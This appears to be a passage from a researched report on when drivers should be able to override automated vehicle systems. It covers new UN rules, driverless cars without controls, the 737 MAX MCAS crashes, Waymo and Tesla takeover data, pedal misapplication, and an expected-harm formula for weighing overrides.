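In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-rules forum approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems at Level 3 and above, Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Both are broader than Regulation 157, which covers one kind of motorway system. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists cars, buses and lorries among the vehicles Regulation 185 covers.

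Neither text yet binds a carmaker. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, so it can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gave an earlier date, about a month after the June vote, but the UN's formal notice is more authoritative.

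Regulation 185 will bind the countries that apply it, which are likely to include EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each country is expected to begin its own rule-making but can decline to adopt the template if it explains why in writing.

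China has issued a mandatory standard that, according to GlobalAutoRegs, takes effect in July 2027 for new models and July 2028 for all models. The standard requires a Level 3 car to bring itself to a safe stop if the driver doesn't take over when asked.

The new UN rules rely less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does, and more on the manufacturer's safety argument and on monitoring cars in use. UN News (2026) reports that the cars must also store safety-relevant data. If the records include drivers' inputs, investigators could use them to learn which overrides prevented crashes and which caused them.

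The new draft UN rules may give drivers less authority to override. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, lists disabling the manual controls during automated driving as an example of a safeguard against misuse. This would prevent a passenger from causing a crash by grabbing the wheel, but it would also prevent an alert driver from correcting a mistake at once, unless the car offered another way to take over.

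The rules also refine what counts as being ready to drive. A draft explanation summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) divides the relevant view into zones, including the windscreen, the mirrors and the side windows. Depending on the situation, a person may need to have looked at more than one. Such a check might have detected the drivers in Schnebelen and colleagues' experiment who looked ahead but missed the car beside them. The check would also take time, so the car would have to keep itself safe until the driver finished looking.

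Another draft explanation calls for tests with people whose skills are typical of real users, not just with engineers. This matters for override because a test engineer knows how hard to turn the wheel and what the car will do next.

These provisions are likely to change. The UN group behind the rules lists deactivation among the items to improve and remote assistance among the subjects the first version leaves out, and it has asked for three more years to work on them. The Council of the EU also listed the older Regulations 157 and 171 among those due for amendment at the June session, so some of the 2023 clauses may already have new wording.

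### Cars without driver controls

People can't override a car in the usual way if it has no steering wheel or pedals, and many vehicle standards are written for cars that have them. In June 2026 the UN amended around ninety regulations to accommodate automated vehicles, including those without manual controls. In the US, NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) proposes to exempt such vehicles from a gear-selection requirement.

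Passengers can usually request a stop. Waymo passengers have a button that tells the car to pull over, and EU rules require fully automated vehicles to have some means of requesting a stop. A request takes longer to stop the car than an override. Suppose a passenger in a car at 50 km/h takes 2.5 seconds to notice a hazard and find the button, and the car then brakes gently at 4 m/s². It stops after 59 m, while a driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked at 8 m/s² would stop after 33 m. The car will travel much further if it first looks for a safe place to pull over.

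A stop button is more useful when a mistake unfolds slowly, such as when the car enters a closed lane, because the passenger may have several seconds to press it. Stopping may still not be the safest response if the car is already among road workers or in fast traffic.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows what can happen when nobody in the car can intervene. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty driverless Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The software then misjudged the kind of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m. A person in the driver's seat would probably have known that she was under the car and not moved it.

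Remote workers don't fill this gap, because they mostly give advice to the car's software. Waymo's system works similarly, and its software can reject the advice. A remote worker in this role has less authority over the car than a Level 2 driver with a hand on the wheel. UN drafters disagreed for a time about how to define the remote worker's role. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal that treats "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" as two names for this kind of help.

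Police and firefighters need to direct these cars too. Under draft UN guidance, a car should respond to instructions such as pulling over, giving way or avoiding a particular road. Officers might give these instructions with lights, sirens, speech or signs. If the car can't comply by itself, the manufacturer may use remote help or let the officer drive. With conditional automation, the car can hand control to the person in the driver's seat.

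An officer can drive a converted Jaguar, which keeps its original steering wheel, but not Zoox's purpose-built car, which has none. California has therefore required a voice link between the car and the company, and lets emergency officials tell a fleet to leave or avoid an area. These powers help clear a street for a fire engine, but they can't prevent a collision that is two seconds away.

### Fighter jets and the Boeing 737 MAX

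Aviation has one example of automation that successfully overrides expert pilots and one of automation that expert pilots could not control. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

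The automatic ground collision avoidance system in some fighter jets takes over only after a pilot in control would already have pulled up. If it acted earlier, it could interfere with deliberate low flying, and pilots might turn it off. The pilot can also override the recovery. The system has saved at least ten pilots, including a student who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in 2016. The student's aircraft recovered from the dive by itself.

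Even a highly trained fighter pilot's skill doesn't help when the pilot is unconscious or looking the wrong way. AEB helps inattentive drivers for much the same reason. Avoiding terrain is easier than avoiding traffic in one respect, because terrain is fixed and mapped, whereas avoiding traffic requires predicting what other people will do.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the airflow. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

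The crews could override MCAS with switches on the control column, which interrupted it and reversed its movement of the tail. But it could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switches. On the first flight, off Indonesia, the captain countered it more than 20 times. Pulling back on the column, which stopped some automatic tail movements on earlier 737s, didn't stop MCAS.

Two other switches cut off the tail's electric motor, which also removed the pilots' electric control of the tail. The crew of the second flight, in Ethiopia, used them but could not turn the manual wheel against the air pressure at high speed. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual before the first crash, but it had told airlines how to respond before the second.

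Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct such a fault in about four seconds, but one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after using the cut-off switches, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. So the override could work, but it was too hard to find and use while alarms were sounding and the aircraft was diving.

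Boeing's redesign made MCAS compare two sensors and act only once for each event. It also limited how far MCAS can move the tail, so pilots can always counter it by pulling on the column.

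## Weighing when an override prevents more crashes than it causes

An override can prevent a crash by correcting a system's mistake, or cause one by interrupting a correct action. Which happens more often depends on how reliable the system is, how well the driver judges it and how much time the driver has. In 2019, trained operators in Waymo's test cars seem to have prevented more than half of the contacts the cars would otherwise have had. But ordinary drivers sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake, and some keep pressing it until they crash.

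### The expected-harm rule

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a method for deciding whether a person or a machine should deal with a failure. The method takes into account how often each would miss a real failure or react when there is none, how much harm each mistake would do, and how common failures are.

The same reasoning applies to overrides. Let a be the chance that the system acts wrongly in a certain kind of emergency, which includes doing nothing when it should act. Let h be the chance that the driver corrects such an error in time, and w the chance that the driver overrides a correct action. C1 is the harm from an uncorrected system error, and C2 is the harm from a wrong override. If the driver can't intervene, the expected harm is a·C1. If the driver can, it is:

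a·(1 − h)·C1 + (1 − a)·w·C2

The override therefore reduces harm when:

a·h·C1 > (1 − a)·w·C2

Suppose that the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, that the driver corrects half of the system's errors, and that the driver wrongly overrides 1% of its correct actions. If the system is wrong in 5% of 10,000 emergencies, the driver corrects 250 errors and interrupts 95 correct actions. If the system is wrong in 1%, the driver corrects 50 errors and interrupts 99 correct actions. Under these assumptions, the override does more good than harm when the system is wrong in more than about 2% of emergencies.

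This table shows how the break-even point moves. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | h | w | Override helps if the system is wrong more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driver, a few seconds to act | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| Skilled driver, a few seconds to act | 80% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary driver, about one second | 5% | 1% | 17% |
| Skilled driver, about one second | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
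| Startled driver, about one second | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Ordinary driver, a few seconds, wrong override five times as harmful | 50% | 1% | 9% |

Time matters more than skill in these examples. An override is worth having at a lower automation error rate for an ordinary driver with a few seconds to act than for a skilled driver with one second. Casner, a NASA researcher, told Scientific American that a driver has one second when something appears in front of the car.

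Improving the system weakens the case for an override because it leaves fewer errors to correct, and drivers who come to rely on the system may also correct a smaller share of those errors. Suppose a new version is wrong in 1% of emergencies instead of 5%, and drivers correct 10% of its errors instead of 50%. Overrides would go from preventing about 2.6 times as much harm as they cause to causing about ten times as much as they prevent. Drivers who trust the system may also interrupt it less often when it is right, which would offset some of this change.

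An off switch is more extreme than an override because using it removes the system's correct actions along with its mistakes. In the formula, both h and w become 1. If the two harms are equal, switching the system off helps only when it would be wrong more than half the time. ABS could plausibly be wrong that often on a long gravel track, but not on a paved road.

The harms are often far from equal. Most false braking by AEB is only unpleasant, whereas cancelling correct braking may cause a crash. But false braking may be much more common. If AEB braked falsely 45 times for each time it was needed, a would be 98%. With h at 50% and w at 1%, letting the driver cancel the braking would be worthwhile if a false activation did at least about 1/2,000 as much harm as a cancelled correct one. This is a good reason to let drivers override a single intervention, even where an off switch would be a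 bad idea.

### What Waymo's test operators prevented

The most direct evidence that overrides can help comes from Waymo's tests around Phoenix. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo could use the car's real position, speed and sensor recordings to simulate what its software would have done during the next few seconds. If the simulated car's path crossed another road user's, Waymo used a model of human behaviour to estimate whether that person would have braked or swerved in time.

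The results suggest that operators prevented 27 contacts and made two others less severe. Takeovers did not prevent or soften another 17. So the operators prevented about 59% of the contacts that would have occurred without them.

Most of the contacts were minor, but seven were, or would have been, severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle. The operators prevented or softened five of these. In the simulation of one of the five, the software braked the Waymo car to a stop in its lane for an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road, and that car hit it at 29 mph. In one of the other two, a driver doing 57 mph in a 35 mph zone ran into the back of the Waymo car. In the other, a driver ran a red light.

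Other people's mistakes led to all of these severe events. Under the expected-harm rule, the software's action was still wrong if another available action would have avoided the crash. The software contributed more to four simulated collisions in which it slowed for a right turn and then turned across a car trying to pass on the inside. In each case the operator took over before the turn.

More than 99.9% of takeovers would have led to no contact, so operators took over at least 1,000 times for each contact they prevented. Most of those takeovers were unrelated to safety. Still, if one in 1,000 had caused an equally serious contact, the benefit would have disappeared. Schwall and colleagues don't count contacts caused by takeovers separately, so w remains uncertain.

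The operators were also unusually well prepared. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving and in how the software behaves, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. Their only job was to watch the road and the car. Ordinary owners would probably correct fewer of the software's errors. The software was the 2019 version, so we can't tell from the results how many crashes an operator would prevent in a Waymo car today.

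A simulation can count a crash that another driver would have avoided, or miss one that the driver's distraction would have caused. But it is better evidence than a count of takeovers. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) examined companies' reports on their test cars for 2022 and 2023. Human drivers started 86% of the takeovers on average, some purely out of caution. Only 4% of the reports gave a distinct description of what happened, and the rest don't show whether the override prevented a crash.

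### Autopilot and the takeovers that never happened

In 2019, Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT studied how ordinary drivers take over from Tesla's Autopilot. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* examines 18,928 occasions when Autopilot switched off, 8,729 of which involved a "tricky situation" that could have become dangerous. According to Business Insider, the researchers had cameras in 21 cars and counted a response as late if it took more than a second. They found no late responses.

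Most drivers seem to have acted before the danger developed. Rei reports in *MIT Study*, a Slashdot summary, that drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of the tricky situations and reacted promptly in another 4.5%. Fridman and colleagues suggest that the drivers were alert because they knew Autopilot was imperfect and had seen it fail.

The study left out situations in which Autopilot stayed on, so a driver who was looking at a phone and never noticed the danger would not appear in the data. The result would imply that the drivers almost never failed only if it covered all the tricky situations they met. Estimating h requires the missing cases, because h is the share of all system errors that the driver corrects.

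The drivers were not typical either. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* points out that people who borrowed MIT's cars had passed a driving-record check and received more training than most buyers. Many of the owners came from online forums for Tesla enthusiasts and may have wanted to make the system look good. The data contained no crashes.

According to Electrek, a later MIT study found that drivers paid noticeably less attention while Autopilot was on. The study covered 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off, according to Input's *Tesla's Autopilot makes drivers less attentive to the road*. This is compatible with the earlier study, because a driver may look away more often and still take over in time in nearly every situation he or she notices.

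Takeovers on real roads don't seem to be dangerous in themselves. NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* recorded five minor crashes and 66 near-crashes among drivers using partial automation in everyday traffic, and none was associated with a request from the car to intervene. This is reassuring about routine handovers, but the study covered too few emergencies to show how often a startled driver makes things worse.

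People also override for reasons other than safety. The 103 Tesla users interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) sometimes switched the system off because passengers were uncomfortable or its driving was embarrassing. These overrides may be unnecessary, but they seldom do harm. It is more worrying that, in British trials of speed assistance that drivers could override, the people who stood to benefit most tended to override it more often.

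### Pressing the wrong pedal

The clearest example of a harmful input is pressing the accelerator instead of the brake. Estimates of how many crashes this causes differ by a factor of about 90. *Pedal Application Errors*, a report for NHTSA, found evidence of about 15 a month in the US but warned that many go unrecorded, while Claims Journal (2015) gives a figure of nearly 16,000 a year.

Smith (2022), in *Pedal Misapplication*, shows why the estimates differ. Searching written crash reports, he found pedal errors described in about 0.2% of crashes. In recordings from a study that put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars, he confirmed pedal errors in 13 of 1,143 crashes, or 1.1%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 1.9%. The study also included very minor contacts and deliberately recruited many young and old drivers, so the share may be lower among crashes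 that police record.

Drivers don't always realise what they have done, so extra time helps only if they use it to reconsider. In one of Smith's cases, an elderly driver pulling into a parking space pressed the accelerator hard several times without ever touching the brake, and reached for the ignition, apparently thinking the car was faulty. *Age-related differences in correction behavior for unintended acceleration* cites an analysis in which drivers who caused serious crashes kept pressing the accelerator for 1 to 12 seconds.

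Experience doesn't prevent drivers from pressing the wrong pedal. Many drivers aged 75 or over in Japan must have been driving for half a century, yet pedal error causes about 6% of their fatal crashes, compared with 0.8% for younger drivers. These percentages are calculated from figures in *Effects of aging on foot pedal responses to visual stimuli*, which reports that mistakes in operating the car cause 31% of the older group's fatal crashes and that 20% of those mistakes are pedal errors. For younger drivers, the figures are 16% and 5%.

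Systems that stop a car when the driver presses the wrong pedal can work well at low speed. Toyota's *Pedal misapplication and vehicle reversing accidents in parking spaces* (2016) reports about 70% fewer pedal-error crashes in car parks among cars with sensors that detect nearby obstacles. Automotive Fleet's *Toyota's Intelligent Clearance Sonar* reports that about 26,000 of the 63,000 cars studied had the system, and that Toyota relied on customers to say whether they had pressed the wrong pedal. Some may have been embarrassed to admit it or may have blamed the car, which would make the number of crashes uncertain. But this would explain the 70% difference only if owners of equipped cars were much less willing to admit the mistake.

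Ignoring the accelerator may not be enough, because the car is often already moving. Smith simulated real pedal-error crashes with a system that cut the driver's acceleration, and found that it did little unless it also braked. This is a reason to give the machine more authority when it has good evidence of a pedal error, and regulators have begun to do so. Japan will require such systems in new automatic cars from September 2028, according to Japan Today's *All cars in Japan to have systems preventing accidents*.

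At higher speeds, it is harder to tell a mistake from a deliberate attempt to accelerate out of danger. *Research on Pedal Operation Characteristics for Detecting Pedal Misapplication* (2025) notes that current systems work only from a standstill up to creeping speed. A driver in a parking space almost never has a good reason to floor the accelerator towards a wall, so blocking the accelerator there does little harm.

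### Keeping the override in every case

A driver's override is valuable because it can work even when the designers didn't foresee the problem. The driver may recognise roadworks, a trapped pedestrian or a faulty sensor that the software misinterprets. Bainbridge describes leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions as the "classic" approach in industry.

A second argument for keeping the override concerns responsibility. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible when an autonomous system causes harm that nobody foresaw. If drivers can still intervene, at least someone in the car could have acted differently. It would be unfair to take away that ability and still blame the driver.

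People may also object to a machine endangering them against their will. A driver who accepts automation for convenience has not necessarily agreed to give up the ability to intervene when it steers towards a barrier.

The evidence supports the first argument when mistakes develop slowly. Waymo's operators often noticed trouble that the software did not handle, and Autopilot users usually took over before the danger developed. The support is much weaker in the last second before a crash. If an unforeseen failure leaves no time to react, the driver can't help, and the override adds only the risk of a wrong input.

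Responsibility can also be a reason not to keep an override, because one that no driver could use in time protects the manufacturer more than the driver. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that it may be unwise to blame someone for a crash just because they had formal authority, if they had too little time to use it.

Consent is harder to settle with data. A driver's override also affects people outside the car, such as a pedestrian in a car park who has not agreed to bear the risk of a stranger's pedal error. A driver's objection to automated intervention is strongest when only the driver is at risk, which is rare on a public road.

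### Limiting the override when a collision is imminent

One compromise is to let the driver override freely until a collision is close, and then let the machine resist. Inagaki and Sheridan analyse two situations in which this might help. In one, the car ahead brakes and the driver does nothing. In the other, the driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car approaching from behind.

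If the machine's judgement is right, acting always prevents at least as many crashes as warning, because some drivers ignore a warning or respond too late. For the lane change, the machine can act in two ways. "Hard protection" ignores the driver's steering for a moment. "Soft protection" makes the wheel stiffer but lets the driver push through. The chance of preventing a collision is:

- warning: P(detects the lane change) × P(recognises the danger) × P(driver heeds the warning)
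- soft protection: P(detects the lane change) × P(recognises the danger) × P(driver gives way)
- hard protection: P(detects the lane change) × P(recognises the danger)

The machine can also mistake a safe lane change for a dangerous one. Suppose it detects 95% of lane changes, recognises 95% of dangerous ones and misjudges 1% of safe ones. Half of drivers heed a warning, and 80% give way to a stiff wheel. The results below assume that 100 out of 100,000 lane changes are dangerous.

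| | Collisions prevented | Safe lane changes wrongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 45 | 949 |
| Soft protection | 72 | 949 |
| Hard protection | 90 | 949 |

Hard protection prevents 18 more collisions than soft protection, but drivers can't override it when the machine is wrong. If drivers with soft protection always push through the stiff wheel in those cases, hard protection is better only if fewer than 18 of the 949 blocked lane changes, or 1.9%, lead to an equally bad crash. On an ordinary trip, a blocked lane change is usually just annoying, but a driver swerving around a fallen load may have nowhere else to go.

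Waiting until danger is imminent improves the odds, because a much larger share of situations are really dangerous by then. It also leaves a person less time to do better. A car with rear sensors and hard protection could have saved many of the drivers in Schnebelen and colleagues' experiment.

However, drivers dislike being blocked. Inagaki and Sheridan describe simulator experiments in which the machine never made a mistake. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but they did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, even though it prevented more collisions than warnings did. They seem more willing to let a machine do what they forgot to do than to let it stop them from doing what they want. A real machine that sometimes blocked safe manoeuvres would presumably be even less popular.

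Inagaki and Sheridan suggest soft protection as a way around this problem. It works best for a driver who has not seen the other car, because the resistance prompts them to look again. A frightened driver may just push harder, so the case for hard protection is stronger in the last second than earlier.

### Removing the override where machines do better

The case for removing the driver's controls is simplest in a driverless taxi. A passenger who is reading has almost no chance of correcting an error within a second or two, but could still grab the wheel in a panic. If h and w are equally small, an override helps only when the system is wrong more than half the time. Waymo achieved its record of about 80% fewer injury crashes with no one in the driver's seat. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in June 2026 US regulators proposed dropping the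 requirement for a brake pedal in highly automated cars.

Even a machine that drives better than people might crash less with a person there to correct it, so we should compare the machine with and without an override. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes in 271 million miles. Suppose an attentive person in the driver's seat could have prevented a fifth of them, or about 37. The override would then be worth having if wrong interventions caused fewer than 37 injury crashes over the same distance, or one every 7.4 million miles.

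That is about 28 times as rare as injury crashes among human drivers in the same places. It may be achievable, since the person would intervene only occasionally. A paid operator might manage it, but a passenger glancing up from a phone probably would not. The figure of one fifth is a guess, however, and many of the 183 crashes were probably unavoidable because another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

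An average also hides differences between situations. A person who couldn't help at a junction could still have kept Waymo's cars out of the closed freeway lanes. Removing the steering wheel also prevents that kind of correction, though a stop button keeps some of the benefit with little risk of a violent, mistaken input.

The evidence for removing driver controls also applies only to conditions in which the automated system has been tested or used. Results from mapped cities with little snow can't show that a human driver would be useless on an icy mountain road. A carmaker that wants to remove the controls from cars used on such roads would need crash data or realistic tests from similar roads.

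### Wider authority for skilled drivers

The expected-harm rule gives skilled drivers a reason to ask for more control. In the first table, when drivers have a few seconds to act, an override helps a skilled driver if the system is wrong more than 0.6% of the time, but helps an ordinary driver only if it is wrong more than 2% of the time. If the system's error rate is between those two figures, a car should accept the skilled driver's override and resist the ordinary driver's. Inagaki and Sheridan make the related point that no single alarm threshold can suit drivers with different levels of skill.

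The gap is narrow, though, and the advantage depends on the driver making few wrong overrides as well as many right ones. A racing driver who controls a skid expertly may still misjudge whether the automation has detected a pedestrian. The poor road records of the club racers are a reason not to grant override privileges for car control alone.

Drivers' ratings of their own skill are not a safe basis for giving them more authority to override the automation. The motorcyclists' ratings of their own braking were informative, but one self-described expert still braked much less well than the best riders. Drivers would also have a reason to exaggerate if a high rating gave them more control.

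Familiarity with a system doesn't guarantee that a driver will use it safely. The Drive quotes Elon Musk as saying that serious Autopilot crashes almost always involve experienced users, because they become complacent.

An objective test would have to measure both h and w. The examiner could put the driver in a simulator, make the automation fail without warning in some emergencies and act correctly in others, and count the right and wrong overrides. Measuring h roughly is feasible. A driver who corrected 16 of 20 errors would have an estimated success rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%. Showing that w is below 1% is much harder, because the driver would have to face about 300 correct interventions without wrongly overriding any, and by then the emergencies would no longer be a surprise.

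A shorter test would let through many people who should fail. *Effect of Behavioral Precaution on Braking Operation of Elderly Drivers* describes a system that uses the way older drivers prepare to brake near junctions to predict how well they cope with a risk of collision. Its predictions are right 70% of the time. Suppose a test for wider authority were also 70% accurate, for both skilled and unskilled drivers, and one applicant in ten was skilled. Of 1,000 applicants, 70 skilled drivers and 270 unskilled ones would pass, so about four-fifths of those given wider authority would be unskilled.

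Tests like this are more useful for finding drivers who need extra protection than for deciding who can override the system. If a test wrongly flags a capable driver, that driver gets more help than necessary, which is less dangerous than letting an incapable driver cancel correct braking.

Even an accurate certificate would describe only what a driver could do on the day of the test. A police driver at the end of a night shift may react worse than a rested commuter. The car would need to confirm who was driving and whether they had been watching the road for the last few seconds, which a camera can do only imperfectly.

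Employers can manage these problems more easily than carmakers selling to the public. They can select drivers, train them on one system and limit their hours, as Waymo did with its operators. They could also record every override and simulate what the car would have done without it. One driver might have too few serious overrides in a year to judge, but records from a fleet of several thousand could show whether trained drivers' overrides prevent more crashes than they cause, and in which kinds of emergency.
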